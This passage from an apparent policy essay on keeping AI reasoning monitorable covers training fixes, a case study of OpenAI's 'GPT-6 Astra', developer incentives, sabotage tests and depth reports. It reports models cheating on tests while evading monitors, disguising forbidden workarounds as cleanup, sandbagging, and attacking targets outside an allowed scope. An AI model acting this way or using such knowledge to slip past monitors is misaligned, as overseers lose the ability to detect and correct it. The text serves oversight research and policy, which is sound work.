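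Developers can limit spillover by separating the reasoning from the answer. One way is to apply penalties for a bad answer only to the answer's tokens, so that training doesn't directly favour the reasoning that happened to precede a good one. Another is to use one model to reason and a second to write the answer, so that habits learned from writing answers don't pass to the reasoning through shared weights. Drori and colleagues report that fixes of this kind gave a better balance of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. The drawback of the second method is having to train and run two models.

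Separation also helps with a commercial problem. If customers can read the chain of thought, the developer will want to train it to be polite and follow company policies. Baker and colleagues suggest showing customers a summary from another model and leaving the original untrained.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues try to repair the chain of thought by training it, but without a monitor. They reward it for carrying information about the output:

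1. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, each with a chain of thought and an output.
2. The software calculates how likely the model is to produce each output after its own chain of thought.
3. It calculates the average likelihood of the same output after each of the sampled chains of thought.
4. The reward is higher the more the first figure exceeds the second.

As a formula:

reward = (1 / output length) × [log p(output after its own reasoning) − log (average p(output after each sampled reasoning))]

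Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains of thought, the reward would be zero, so bland reasoning that would fit any action gets no reward.

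The method gives the top quarter of chains of thought in each group the same reward, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without that penalty, a model could raise its score by inventing a private code in which "check the file" means "edit the test".

Anwar and colleagues tried this on models they had deliberately damaged, including a small coding model trained to cheat while evading a monitor and the customer-support model that had been given text about monitoring.

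| Model | Measure | Damaged | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding | False alarms on honest attempts | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Attempts that deny the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding model, undetected cheating fell from about 85 attempts in 100 to about 17. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less. If it had cheated as often as before, better detection would have lowered the figure only to about 54. The researchers traced the improvement mainly to the model choosing chains of thought that already led it to correct code, so the method might help less when a model has no honest solution available.

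On the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24%. The method also helped models whose monitorability had not been reduced. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, unsafe behaviour hardly changed, but a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting it from partial chains of thought rose from 61% to 66%, so the text itself seems to have become more informative.

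Rewarding a chain of thought for predicting the output has a weakness, because it can predict the output without explaining it. A model could write its finished code at the end of its reasoning and then copy it into the answer. This would earn a high reward but add nothing to what a monitor could learn from the code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues more generally that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract it.

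Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning affected the final answer more after training. On science questions, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 42% to at most 45%, which is within the margin of error. They found no meaningful increase in CoT controllability. They haven't tested whether the gains survive further training or extend to misbehaviour that arose naturally in a stronger model, so a rule shouldn't allow this training to replace keeping graders away from the reasoning.

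Other researchers use a judge to train for monitorability. One of three methods in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards models based on a larger model's verdicts, and three different monitors then test the result. Using different monitors matters because a model may learn to satisfy one judge without becoming easier for others to read. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to directly reward monitors' accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains.

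### The case for supervising the reasoning

Some researchers have long argued for the opposite policy, process supervision, in which graders score the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. A model rewarded only for results can reach them by any route, including cheating, and has no reason to write down more than it needs. If graders reward complete and sensible steps, the model should write more of them. Baker and colleagues report that Ought, a research organisation, called this approach "safety by construction", and they agree that it has helped models reach correct conclusions for the right reasons.

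But their own experiment was a form of process supervision, and it produced hidden cheating. The two findings are compatible, because the effect depends on what the graders reward. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a paper on when developers can safely train the chain of thought, distinguishes the reward for the output from the reward for the reasoning. If the output reward favours cheating and the reasoning reward penalises any mention of it, the two conflict, and the model can satisfy both by cheating without mentioning it. Rewarding a model for showing its working on a maths problem creates no such conflict, because the working also helps it reach the answer.

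This favours process supervision on tasks where the result is easy to check and cheating is nearly impossible, but counts against it on long tasks with tools, where developers know that some tests are faulty but don't know which. Hidden planning is also most worrying on those long tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest that supervising only part of the chain of thought might keep some of the benefits.

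An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same long tasks, some of which would contain hidden flaws that allow cheating. They would reward one copy only for results and a second copy for both results and complete reasoning. They would need a reliable record of the cheating and a monitor that played no part in training. They would also have to keep training well after the second copy starts to look better, since Baker and colleagues' model also looked better for the first quarter of its training. If the second copy still wrote down its cheating at the end, including on tasks whose reasoning nobody had graded, developers would have good reason to drop the ban on grading the chain of thought.

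## Applying the checks to one model: GPT-6 Astra

To apply a writing rule to a finished model, an assessor would examine the model's architecture, test what it can do without writing, and then test whether its written reasoning reveals its plans. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and enough public evidence exists to attempt all three checks.

### The architecture

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. Its source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development.

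Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored Korbak and colleagues' call for research into preserving readable reasoning.

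Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If OpenAI made looping normal, other companies might copy it and go further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned.

Pachocki replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post. According to Kahn, Pachocki also said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

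If Pachocki measured depth between readable points, as Redwood's standard requires, then Astra doesn't do long stretches of reasoning in vectors. Doubling the depth of the 60-layer example model would raise it from 5,160 steps to 10,320, while passing a vector along with each of 1,000 tokens would raise it to 5.16 million. GPT-4's depth is secret, but a model that passed vectors along in this way would be far more than twice as deep as any ordinary transformer.

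A depth twice GPT-4's isn't surprising for a model of Astra's date. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that ordinary scaling makes transformers about 22% deeper each year, which doubles their depth in three and a half years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, so a leading model with no loops might have been just as deep by now. The strongest reactions to Astra itself therefore look overdone, although the worry about precedent doesn't depend on how deep the model is.

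Kahn also describes a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer. That isn't true of Astra, because OpenAI has published readable examples of its chains of thought.

Pachocki's figure still leaves an assessor with several questions:

- Did he measure the depth of one pass, or the longest path between readable points, which would be far greater if the loops share a cache?
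- Does the figure cover the largest number of loops at which Astra works well, or only the number OpenAI normally runs?
- How deep is GPT-4? A developer can't compare Astra with a numerical cap by relating it to another secret model.
- How many loops will the next model use?

An inspector with the full designs could answer all but the last of these questions within hours. Without the designs, outsiders rely partly on what Raschka calls rumours about the architecture.

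### What Astra can do without writing

In the UK AISI maths test described earlier, Astra's no-CoT time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. The result comes from the system card, OpenAI's report on Astra's safety tests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The apparent agreement is less convincing because the estimate depends on imaginary long tasks that the researchers added. When they instead removed every benchmark on which Astra's scores hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes. In a comment on the LessWrong version, the reader who had objected to the imaginary tasks concluded that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would be "somewhere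 north of 8 minutes". That is a fair reading of the data, and it still means Astra can do much more without writing than earlier models could.

The 50% horizon also doesn't show how unreliable this ability is. With the same imaginary tasks included, Astra's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half. Reliability matters for hidden planning because a failed attempt to deceive a reviewer leaves actions that a monitor can find, so the plan often has to work the first time.

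The gains also varied widely from task to task:

| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract patterns | 1% | 55% |
| Open-ended questions on strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |

Astra is still poor at Sudoku and KenKen, which usually require a player to try a number, follow its consequences and back up if it fails. That process is close to plan search. Astra improved far more on abstract patterns, where noticing the right rule at once may help. The scheming questions would matter most to an assessor, but there were only 97. Astra could also write more than one token in reply, so it may have done some of its reasoning in the answer.

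Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, because the researchers told Astra, but not earlier models, to give its answer as the first token. They also drew one answer per question instead of eight. They doubted that either change mattered much. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a mode with reasoning switched off, but outsiders can still run such tests. With the reasoning effort set to low, Astra wrote no hidden reasoning in any of about 71,000 samples.

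These tests all ask for short answers or short pieces of text. UK AISI also wanted to test Astra as an agent, working through long tasks with tools, but couldn't complete those tests. It therefore couldn't tell how far Astra's new abilities would help it get past a monitor in practice, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for a rule about planning. An agent gets information back after each action, so it might link many short bursts of unwritten planning into a longer plan, or it might lose track after two or three. An assessor can't work out which is more likely from a maths horizon of half an hour.

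### What its written reasoning reveals

OpenAI ran Astra through the monitorability tests described earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, its score was lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The difference shrank as the chains of thought got longer.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower on almost every test. This fits the results on unwritten ability, since a model that can solve a task in its activations needs to write less. A larger reasoning budget might restore some of the written reasoning a monitor needs, but it would cost the developer more.

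On two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. The testers inserted material that changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that material. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more open about getting around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a plausible explanation that is wrong or incomplete creates the same difficulty for a monitor whether or not it is deliberate.

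Monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the inserted material. OpenAI traced other parts to flaws in the tests. A monitor with the full record still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

CoT controllability rose sharply. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared those between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

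| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In UK AISI's own test, controllability was 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two tests' results are far apart, so a rule that limits controllability would have to specify the test and the length of text.

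Two of OpenAI's examples show why a single score isn't enough. In one, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did, but its reasoning was still easy to follow, so a monitor would lose no information. In the other, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for an official's nickname. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, and its chain of thought contains no trace of how it found the answer.

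UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It also had some early evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read late in a long task. Outside users receive only summaries of the reasoning, and UK AISI found that these were often missing, with up to 80% absent on long simulated hacking tasks. An outside monitor that depends on the summaries would then have very little to read.

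OpenAI found no evidence of encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text carries hidden work. Its main evidence is the test in which Astra couldn't secretly solve hard maths problems during a programming job. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* offers some indirect support, because Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at hiding messages in text, despite its gains elsewhere. The notebook objection still applies to the conclusion in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

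When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it got past monitors that read only its chain of thought more often than Sol did. The same sometimes happened when Astra merely had information about a monitor. In these tests, monitors that also checked its actions usually caught sabotage but rarely caught deliberate underperformance.

Astra's written reasoning still gives a monitor useful information when nothing pushes the model to hide it. A subset of records from UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises was chosen because they were likely to show violations. In every one of these records, Astra considered which targets were in scope, and it often then attacked targets outside that scope.

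The drop in monitorability also weakens some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and judged the models' conduct from their chains of thought. It recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Missed detections could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, but a smaller drop in detection could explain some of the difference. Tests based on the models' actions are more convincing. On very hard hacking problems where a forbidden shortcut was available, Sol tried to use it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

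### Four explanations for the decline

The right response depends on the cause. If greater capability is enough to make models harder to monitor, every developer will run into the same problem. If looping is responsible, a depth cap would help. If training or its data is responsible, OpenAI may be able to fix the problem in the next model.

OpenAI favours greater capability as the explanation for the rise in controllability. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place, and "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change. It also reports that controllability has risen together with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The second ability could plausibly cause the first, because a model that can find an answer in its activations is free to write its chain of thought as instructed. But almost everything about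 these models improves from one generation to the next, so a correlation across a few of them is weak evidence that one ability causes the other.

The size of the jump is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Ward and colleagues' median forecast was that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A full year of growth at the usual rate would have doubled Sol's 3.6 minutes to 7.2, leaving a further fourfold gain to explain. Astra may be an unusually large step in capability, or contamination may account for part of the gain. Neither would explain why Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, when OpenAI had found that this kind of training lowered it in earlier models.

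Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a less simple account than the system card. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and names three factors:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between what they grade and what they leave alone.
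- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

Only the last of these is a straightforward gain in capability. Better manipulation of reasoning is largely what needs explaining, and supervising messages is a form of training pressure. OpenAI denies grading the reasoning directly, but training on messages can still spill over into it. Spillover would also fit the rise during reinforcement learning and the shorter, less explicit text. It is probably part of the explanation, although OpenAI hasn't shown how large a part.

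Recurrence probably contributed to the gain in unwritten ability. In Thinking Machines Lab's looped research model, going from one loop to three multiplied the no-CoT horizon by about 2.3. The maths horizon grew 8.6 times from Sol to Astra. If looping had helped Astra by the same factor, it would leave a gain of about 3.7 times unexplained, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. This comparison is only a rough guide because the research model was small and the figures are the company's own, but it suggests that a modest amount of looping could matter more than OpenAI implies without being the main cause.

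The remaining possible cause is pretraining data. The web now contains many discussions of how developers monitor chains of thought, and GPT-OSS-120B learned to write less about deception after training on invented documents on this subject. OpenAI also says it changed the composition of Astra's pretraining data to improve its behaviour. Pretraining data might help explain why Astra leaves out incriminating details, but it does not explain well the ability to alternate capital letters or a rise that came during later training.

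OpenAI added a comparison to the system card on 22 September, when it released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that uses the same types of data and training as Astra. GPT-6 Sol followed 23.2% of the instructions about its chain of thought, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1% than to Astra's 60.9%. It also performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests. This favours the capability explanation, since similar data and training didn't produce anything like Astra's controllability in a weaker model. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a larger model may learn more from the same documents or the same pressure, and we can't use the comparison to test recurrence unless OpenAI discloses whether GPT-6 Sol is looped too.

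### Evidence that would separate the causes

Developers could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Train models of several sizes in the same way, without loops | Monitorability falls steadily as capability rises |
| Recurrence | Train looped and unlooped models to the same overall capability | The looped model is harder to monitor |
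| Training pressure | Repeat part of the reinforcement learning with one model reasoning and another writing the messages | Controllability stops rising |
| Pretraining data | Train copies with and without documents about monitoring | The copy without them writes down more of what a monitor needs |

More than one of these could succeed, because the causes can add up. Small models might also miss an effect that appears only at Astra's scale. OpenAI could partly get around this by testing versions of Astra saved at different points in training. If controllability jumped when OpenAI added a particular set of tasks, those tasks would be a good place to look for the pressure.

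Another experiment, which requires no training, would be for OpenAI to divide the questions in its controllability test into those Astra can answer without a chain of thought and those it can't. If Astra controls its text well only on the questions it can answer without one, unwritten ability explains most of the change. If it does equally well on the others, it has learned to reshape reasoning that it needs. That would be a bigger problem for a rule requiring written reasoning, which depends on necessary reasoning staying readable.

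On present evidence, the decline probably has several causes. Capability best explains the comparison with GPT-6 Sol, but something in reinforcement learning must explain why controllability rose during that training. Looping may also have increased how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

### Would Astra pass?

A cap of twice GPT-4's depth would permit Astra if Pachocki's figure is right and he measured depth the way the cap requires. A cap of one and a half times GPT-4's depth might not. An inspector shouldn't pass Astra based only on a social media post, but could check the figure quickly.

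A pass would also provide limited reassurance, because Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, yet its maths horizon is more than eight times that of its immediate predecessor. A depth cap would prevent a later version with hundreds of loops, but it would have allowed most of what makes Astra harder to monitor.

Whether Astra would be found to violate a ban on unwritten plan search depends on who has the burden of proof. An inspector could not prove a violation, because none of these tests showed Astra comparing plans in its activations and choosing one. If the developer has to show that dangerous planning must pass through text, as a writing rule should require, Astra fails for short or familiar plans, because it can do too much without writing and its chain of thought can leave out what matters. For long and unfamiliar plans, the maths test and the weak puzzle scores suggest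 that Astra still has to write, but an assessor would need the missing agent tests before accepting that.

A sensible inspector would therefore refuse to certify Astra on its chain of thought alone. The inspector could still allow it to do work where harmful actions are easy to recognise, as long as a monitor sees both the actions and the reasoning. OpenAI says it now monitors all of Astra's tool use this way, both inside and outside the company. This monitoring wouldn't be enough for work where a bad result looks like an honest mistake, such as safety research or tests of Astra's own dangerous abilities.

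The missing agent tests have become more urgent since 29 September, when OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work. In one of OpenAI's tests, a dot had to keep track of what it was allowed to do across a series of jobs. The share of samples with a moderate breach rose from 8.6% with five jobs between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten. This shows that good behaviour on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though the breaches aren't evidence of hidden planning. An inspector should require the agent tests to use jobs as long as the ones dots actually do.

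## Getting competing developers to adopt the rule and checking that they keep it

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning in text pays the whole cost, another monitorability tax, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. If latent reasoning became much cheaper or more capable, a developer that followed the writing rule could lose customers to one that didn't.

### Why each developer is tempted to switch

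Suppose developers A and B both sell models that reason in text. Switching to latent reasoning would be worth 3 points to whichever developer did it, through lower costs and a better product. Each switch would also make a serious accident more likely. That risk would cost both developers 2 points, since an accident at either would bring lost customers and harsh new laws for both. The table gives A's points first, then B's:

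| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A switches | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B stays readable, A gets 1 point by switching and 0 by staying. If B switches, A loses 1 point by switching and 2 by staying. Either way, A does better by switching. The same is true for B, so both switch and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

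A penalty could remove the incentive to switch. In this example, a developer gains 1 point by switching, so any penalty above 1 point would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points.

The outcome also depends on how much a developer gains by switching. If the gain were only 1.5 points, each developer would stay readable out of self-interest, because it would lose 2 points from the added risk. If the gain were more than 4 points, both developers would be better off if both switched, and an agreement between them would probably collapse even if the public suffered.

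Nobody knows how large the efficiency gain will be. For the 2025 paper *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers asked an informal sample of technical AI safety people how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches roughly human-level ability. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. One of the researchers guesses that no agreement would survive a gain of more than about three times. The full-bandwidth designs described earlier saved at most about 15% of training compute, so developers would give up far less by agreeing now than they might in a few years.

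Even a modest gain can tempt a developer when competitors are close. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Readable reasoning could spread this way if enough engineers cared about it. But the pressure works only on companies that want the same engineers, and it would have to outweigh any advantage those companies got from latent reasoning. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic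 also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

### Promises, laws and treaties

*Policy Options* considers three ways to keep developers from switching:

- Developers could make a joint voluntary commitment, which might hold if the tax is small.
- A state or national government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought, or refuse to buy models that don't.
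- Governments could make an international agreement if they feared that a domestic rule would drive research abroad or leave their own companies behind.

Government purchasing is the mildest form of legal pressure because it rewards readable models without banning others. But a developer could sell the government a readable model and still use a latent reasoner for its own research, where an AI system may have access to the developer's code and security systems. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover the developer's internal models too.

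The industry already has a voluntary norm. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It also recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and let monitorability scores guide design decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

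The norm is sensible, but it does little to constrain a developer under pressure. Latent reasoning is tempting because all else isn't equal, and the Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Even Astra, with its reported loops, could arguably satisfy the norm, since it still seems to need text for long reasoning.

An agreement could also make things worse. One of the researchers behind *Policy Options* worries that developers might hold back for a while and then abandon the agreement together. They would have large amounts of computing power ready for the newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump suddenly. Allowing small-scale research would reduce the surprise, because everyone would have a better idea of what the designs could do. It would also give people trying to decode vectors something to work on. But it would make it easier for developers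 to switch to these designs, so they should have to disclose the research.

### Limiting designs or testing results

An architecture rule is a commitment not to build certain kinds of model, whatever tests show. A depth cap is one example. An outcome rule is a commitment to use only models that pass a stated test of monitorability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed an outcome rule in 2026 that he hoped both supporters and sceptics of written reasoning could accept:

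1. The developer gives the model an ordinary job and a difficult act of sabotage to carry out secretly alongside it.
2. The developer uses prompts or training to bring out the model's best attempt, a step known as elicitation.
3. A monitor about as capable as the model tries to catch it, using the chain of thought and any interpretability tools the company uses in practice.
4. If the model completes the sabotage without getting caught, the company may not use it, even internally.

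The test asks whether the model could deceive the monitor, not whether it would choose to.

Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training against the chain of thought are bad almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. Some people expect decoders to make latent vectors readable, and others expect reasoning to be more complete when it is graded. Hubinger argues that if they are right, they can prove it by passing the test.

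A critic replied that tests like this cover only the few behaviours evaluators already know to look for, while a chain of thought can reveal others. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the critic. METR learned from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which a sabotage test wouldn't have covered. The critic also mentioned the argument that latent reasoning may make a model more likely to scheme, which can't be measured by a test that orders the model to commit sabotage.

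They also disagreed about what would happen when a model failed. Hubinger says a developer could always resume work, either by improving its monitoring until the monitor could beat the model or by undoing whatever had made the reasoning harder to monitor. The critic expects that a company would do neither properly. Changing the architecture means repeating a very expensive training run, so the company would try something cheaper, such as a little fine-tuning. Its staff, after months of work on a model the company badly wanted to use, would then argue about whether the repair was good enough, and they would have the same argument over every new model.

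Elicitation would leave plenty to argue about, and Hubinger himself calls it the trickiest part. A model that gets too little training for the test may pass by sandbagging, but training it directly against the monitor for long enough may make the test too strict. He suggests giving the model about as much practice at evading monitors as it would realistically get from its normal training. That standard is fair but would be hard for developers to apply. Anthropic, for example, learned only later that some of its graders could see the chain of thought, so it couldn't have known how much practice its models were getting.

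Hubinger answered that it is easier to remove a harmful new design from the next training run once there is clear evidence against it. Before then, its opponents can only predict harm, and a company is unlikely to give up savings because of a prediction.

Recent events give some support to each side. OpenAI published evidence that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, with extra monitoring. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, say in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has also delayed its next model. Developers will sometimes accept a delay, but abandoning an architecture they have already built would be a much larger sacrifice.

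### When the evidence arrives too late

The critic doubted that clear evidence would appear in time. A new architecture might leave unwritten ability unchanged at first and make it grow faster from then on. Suppose an ordinary model and one with a new design both start with a no-CoT time horizon of four minutes. The ordinary design's horizon doubles every twelve months and the new design's every eight:

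| Time since the switch | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 year | 8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2 years | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 3 years | 32 minutes | 91 minutes |

After a year, no current test could reliably distinguish 8 minutes from 11, because the margins of error are too wide. After three years the difference would be obvious, but by then the company might have built its software and research around the new design. The critic therefore wants to settle the matter before developers invest heavily.

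Nobody has shown that latent reasoning behaves this way. Developers could look for the effect sooner by training small models of both designs at several sizes. If the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning rose faster with size in the new design, they would have a warning before building a large model. The result might not hold at full scale, but running the test would be much better than waiting three years.

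Ordinary transformers get better at unwritten reasoning as developers scale them up, and a depth cap does little to stop this. An outcome rule like Hubinger's has an advantage here despite the critic's objections, because developers couldn't use such a model unless their monitoring had kept up with it.

The critic's suggestion to combine the two rules seems right. An inspector can check the architecture before training, when changing it is still fairly cheap, and run the sabotage test before the company starts using the model. The company must then run the same monitor while the model is in use, since a model that fails to evade a monitor in a test may face none in real use, as happened in July.

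The critic would also consider requiring developers to disclose their test results instead of meeting a pass mark. Outsiders would approve the methods and see the unredacted results. Developers would then have less reason to manipulate the tests, so evaluators could include less established ones. For example, a red team might train a hidden harmful goal into a model and see whether auditors notice it. But disclosure alone leaves the payoff table almost unchanged, because a developer could publish a poor result and carry on. It would be better to keep a pass mark for sabotage tests and also publish the more experimental results.

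An architecture rule should also include a condition for ending it. Otherwise it might still forbid vectors long after researchers have learned to read them. A reasonable condition would be that decoders pass the tests described earlier, including the search for planted plans.

### Checking a design that the developer keeps secret

Companies won't publish their architectures, so Redwood Research proposes that they publish depth reports confirmed by outside evaluators. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best model available to the public six months earlier. Image generators and other specialised systems would be exempt.

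Each report would give the rough spread of opaque serial depth across these models, including the depths of the deepest model in regular use and the models staff use most. It would also cover whether agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of one another's caches, because sharing a cache can allow hidden communication while adding little depth.

The evaluators may not need to see the designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to alert the evaluators to false figures. This works better when more people know the design. If each engineer who knows it independently has a 5% chance of alerting the evaluators to a false figure, the chance that at least one does is about 64% with 20 engineers and 14% with three. A stronger check would be to watch the company run Brown-Cohen and colleagues' free program on its own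 code and take away only the result. The evaluators would still need to confirm that this was the code the company actually runs.

A depth report reveals nothing about how a trained model behaves. Redwood therefore also wants outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability and run experiments of their own, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. Its suggested sabotage tests use several levels of elicitation:

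- At the lowest level, testers simply ask the model to complete the sabotage without getting caught.
- They can then search for a better prompt.
- They can fine-tune the model to sabotage secretly, which helps if it is deliberately underperforming.
- They may also train it heavily, taking care that it doesn't just learn to beat one particular monitor.

Publishing the results at each level would make the argument about elicitation somewhat less contentious, because readers could see how much prompting or training a model needed to evade the monitor. A model that evades it after a one-line prompt is much more worrying than one that needs weeks of training.

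Third, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy that explains which designs it considers risky, what evidence would clear them and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose how much it invests in the risky designs, for example as a share of its research computing and staff. That would give outsiders some warning if the company was preparing to switch to one.

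### What the leading companies disclose now

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposes that developers report four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the chain of thought itself, while detection and uplift describe how effective monitoring is. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four, although each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer.

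Developers can therefore report any one of the four indicators, and a developer would find it hard to claim that an indicator is impossible to measure when a competitor already publishes it. The audit covers only what companies disclose, so their figures could still be wrong. None of the four indicators measures architecture, but a depth report would.

The paper also asks developers to give third parties access to chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing them because public attention might tempt companies to tidy them up. Giving inspectors confidential access should avoid most of that pressure, as long as nobody uses the inspectors' complaints to train how models write their reasoning.

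Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. Mowshowitz says the evaluators aren't getting all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company would want to keep a new architecture secret for the same reason. An evaluator who can attend meetings but can't find out how many loops a model runs couldn't verify a depth cap.

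### Training a readable model on a hidden one

A company could get around the rule through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It could keep a latent reasoner in-house and release only an ordinary model trained on the reasoner's text. A depth report on the released model would be accurate, but the company would still have built and used a system that plans in vectors.

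Applying the rule to internal prototypes, as Redwood insists, would catch a company that trained a leading model on text from its own general-purpose latent reasoner, because a reasoner good enough to teach that model would usually be near the frontier itself. But the company could use a latent reasoner that worked only on mathematics, which might fall under the exemption for specialised systems. It could also buy training text from a competitor whose latent reasoner was outside the rule.

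The rule should require a developer to list every model that produced a substantial part of the developer's training text and give the depth of each. If a supplier won't disclose a model's depth, the developer should treat that model as over the cap. An inspector could compare the list with purchase records and the logs of the computers that generated the text. This wouldn't catch small amounts of copied text, and the web already contains writing from many models. A threshold for what counts as substantial would keep the requirement manageable.

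### Antitrust, open models and foreign competitors

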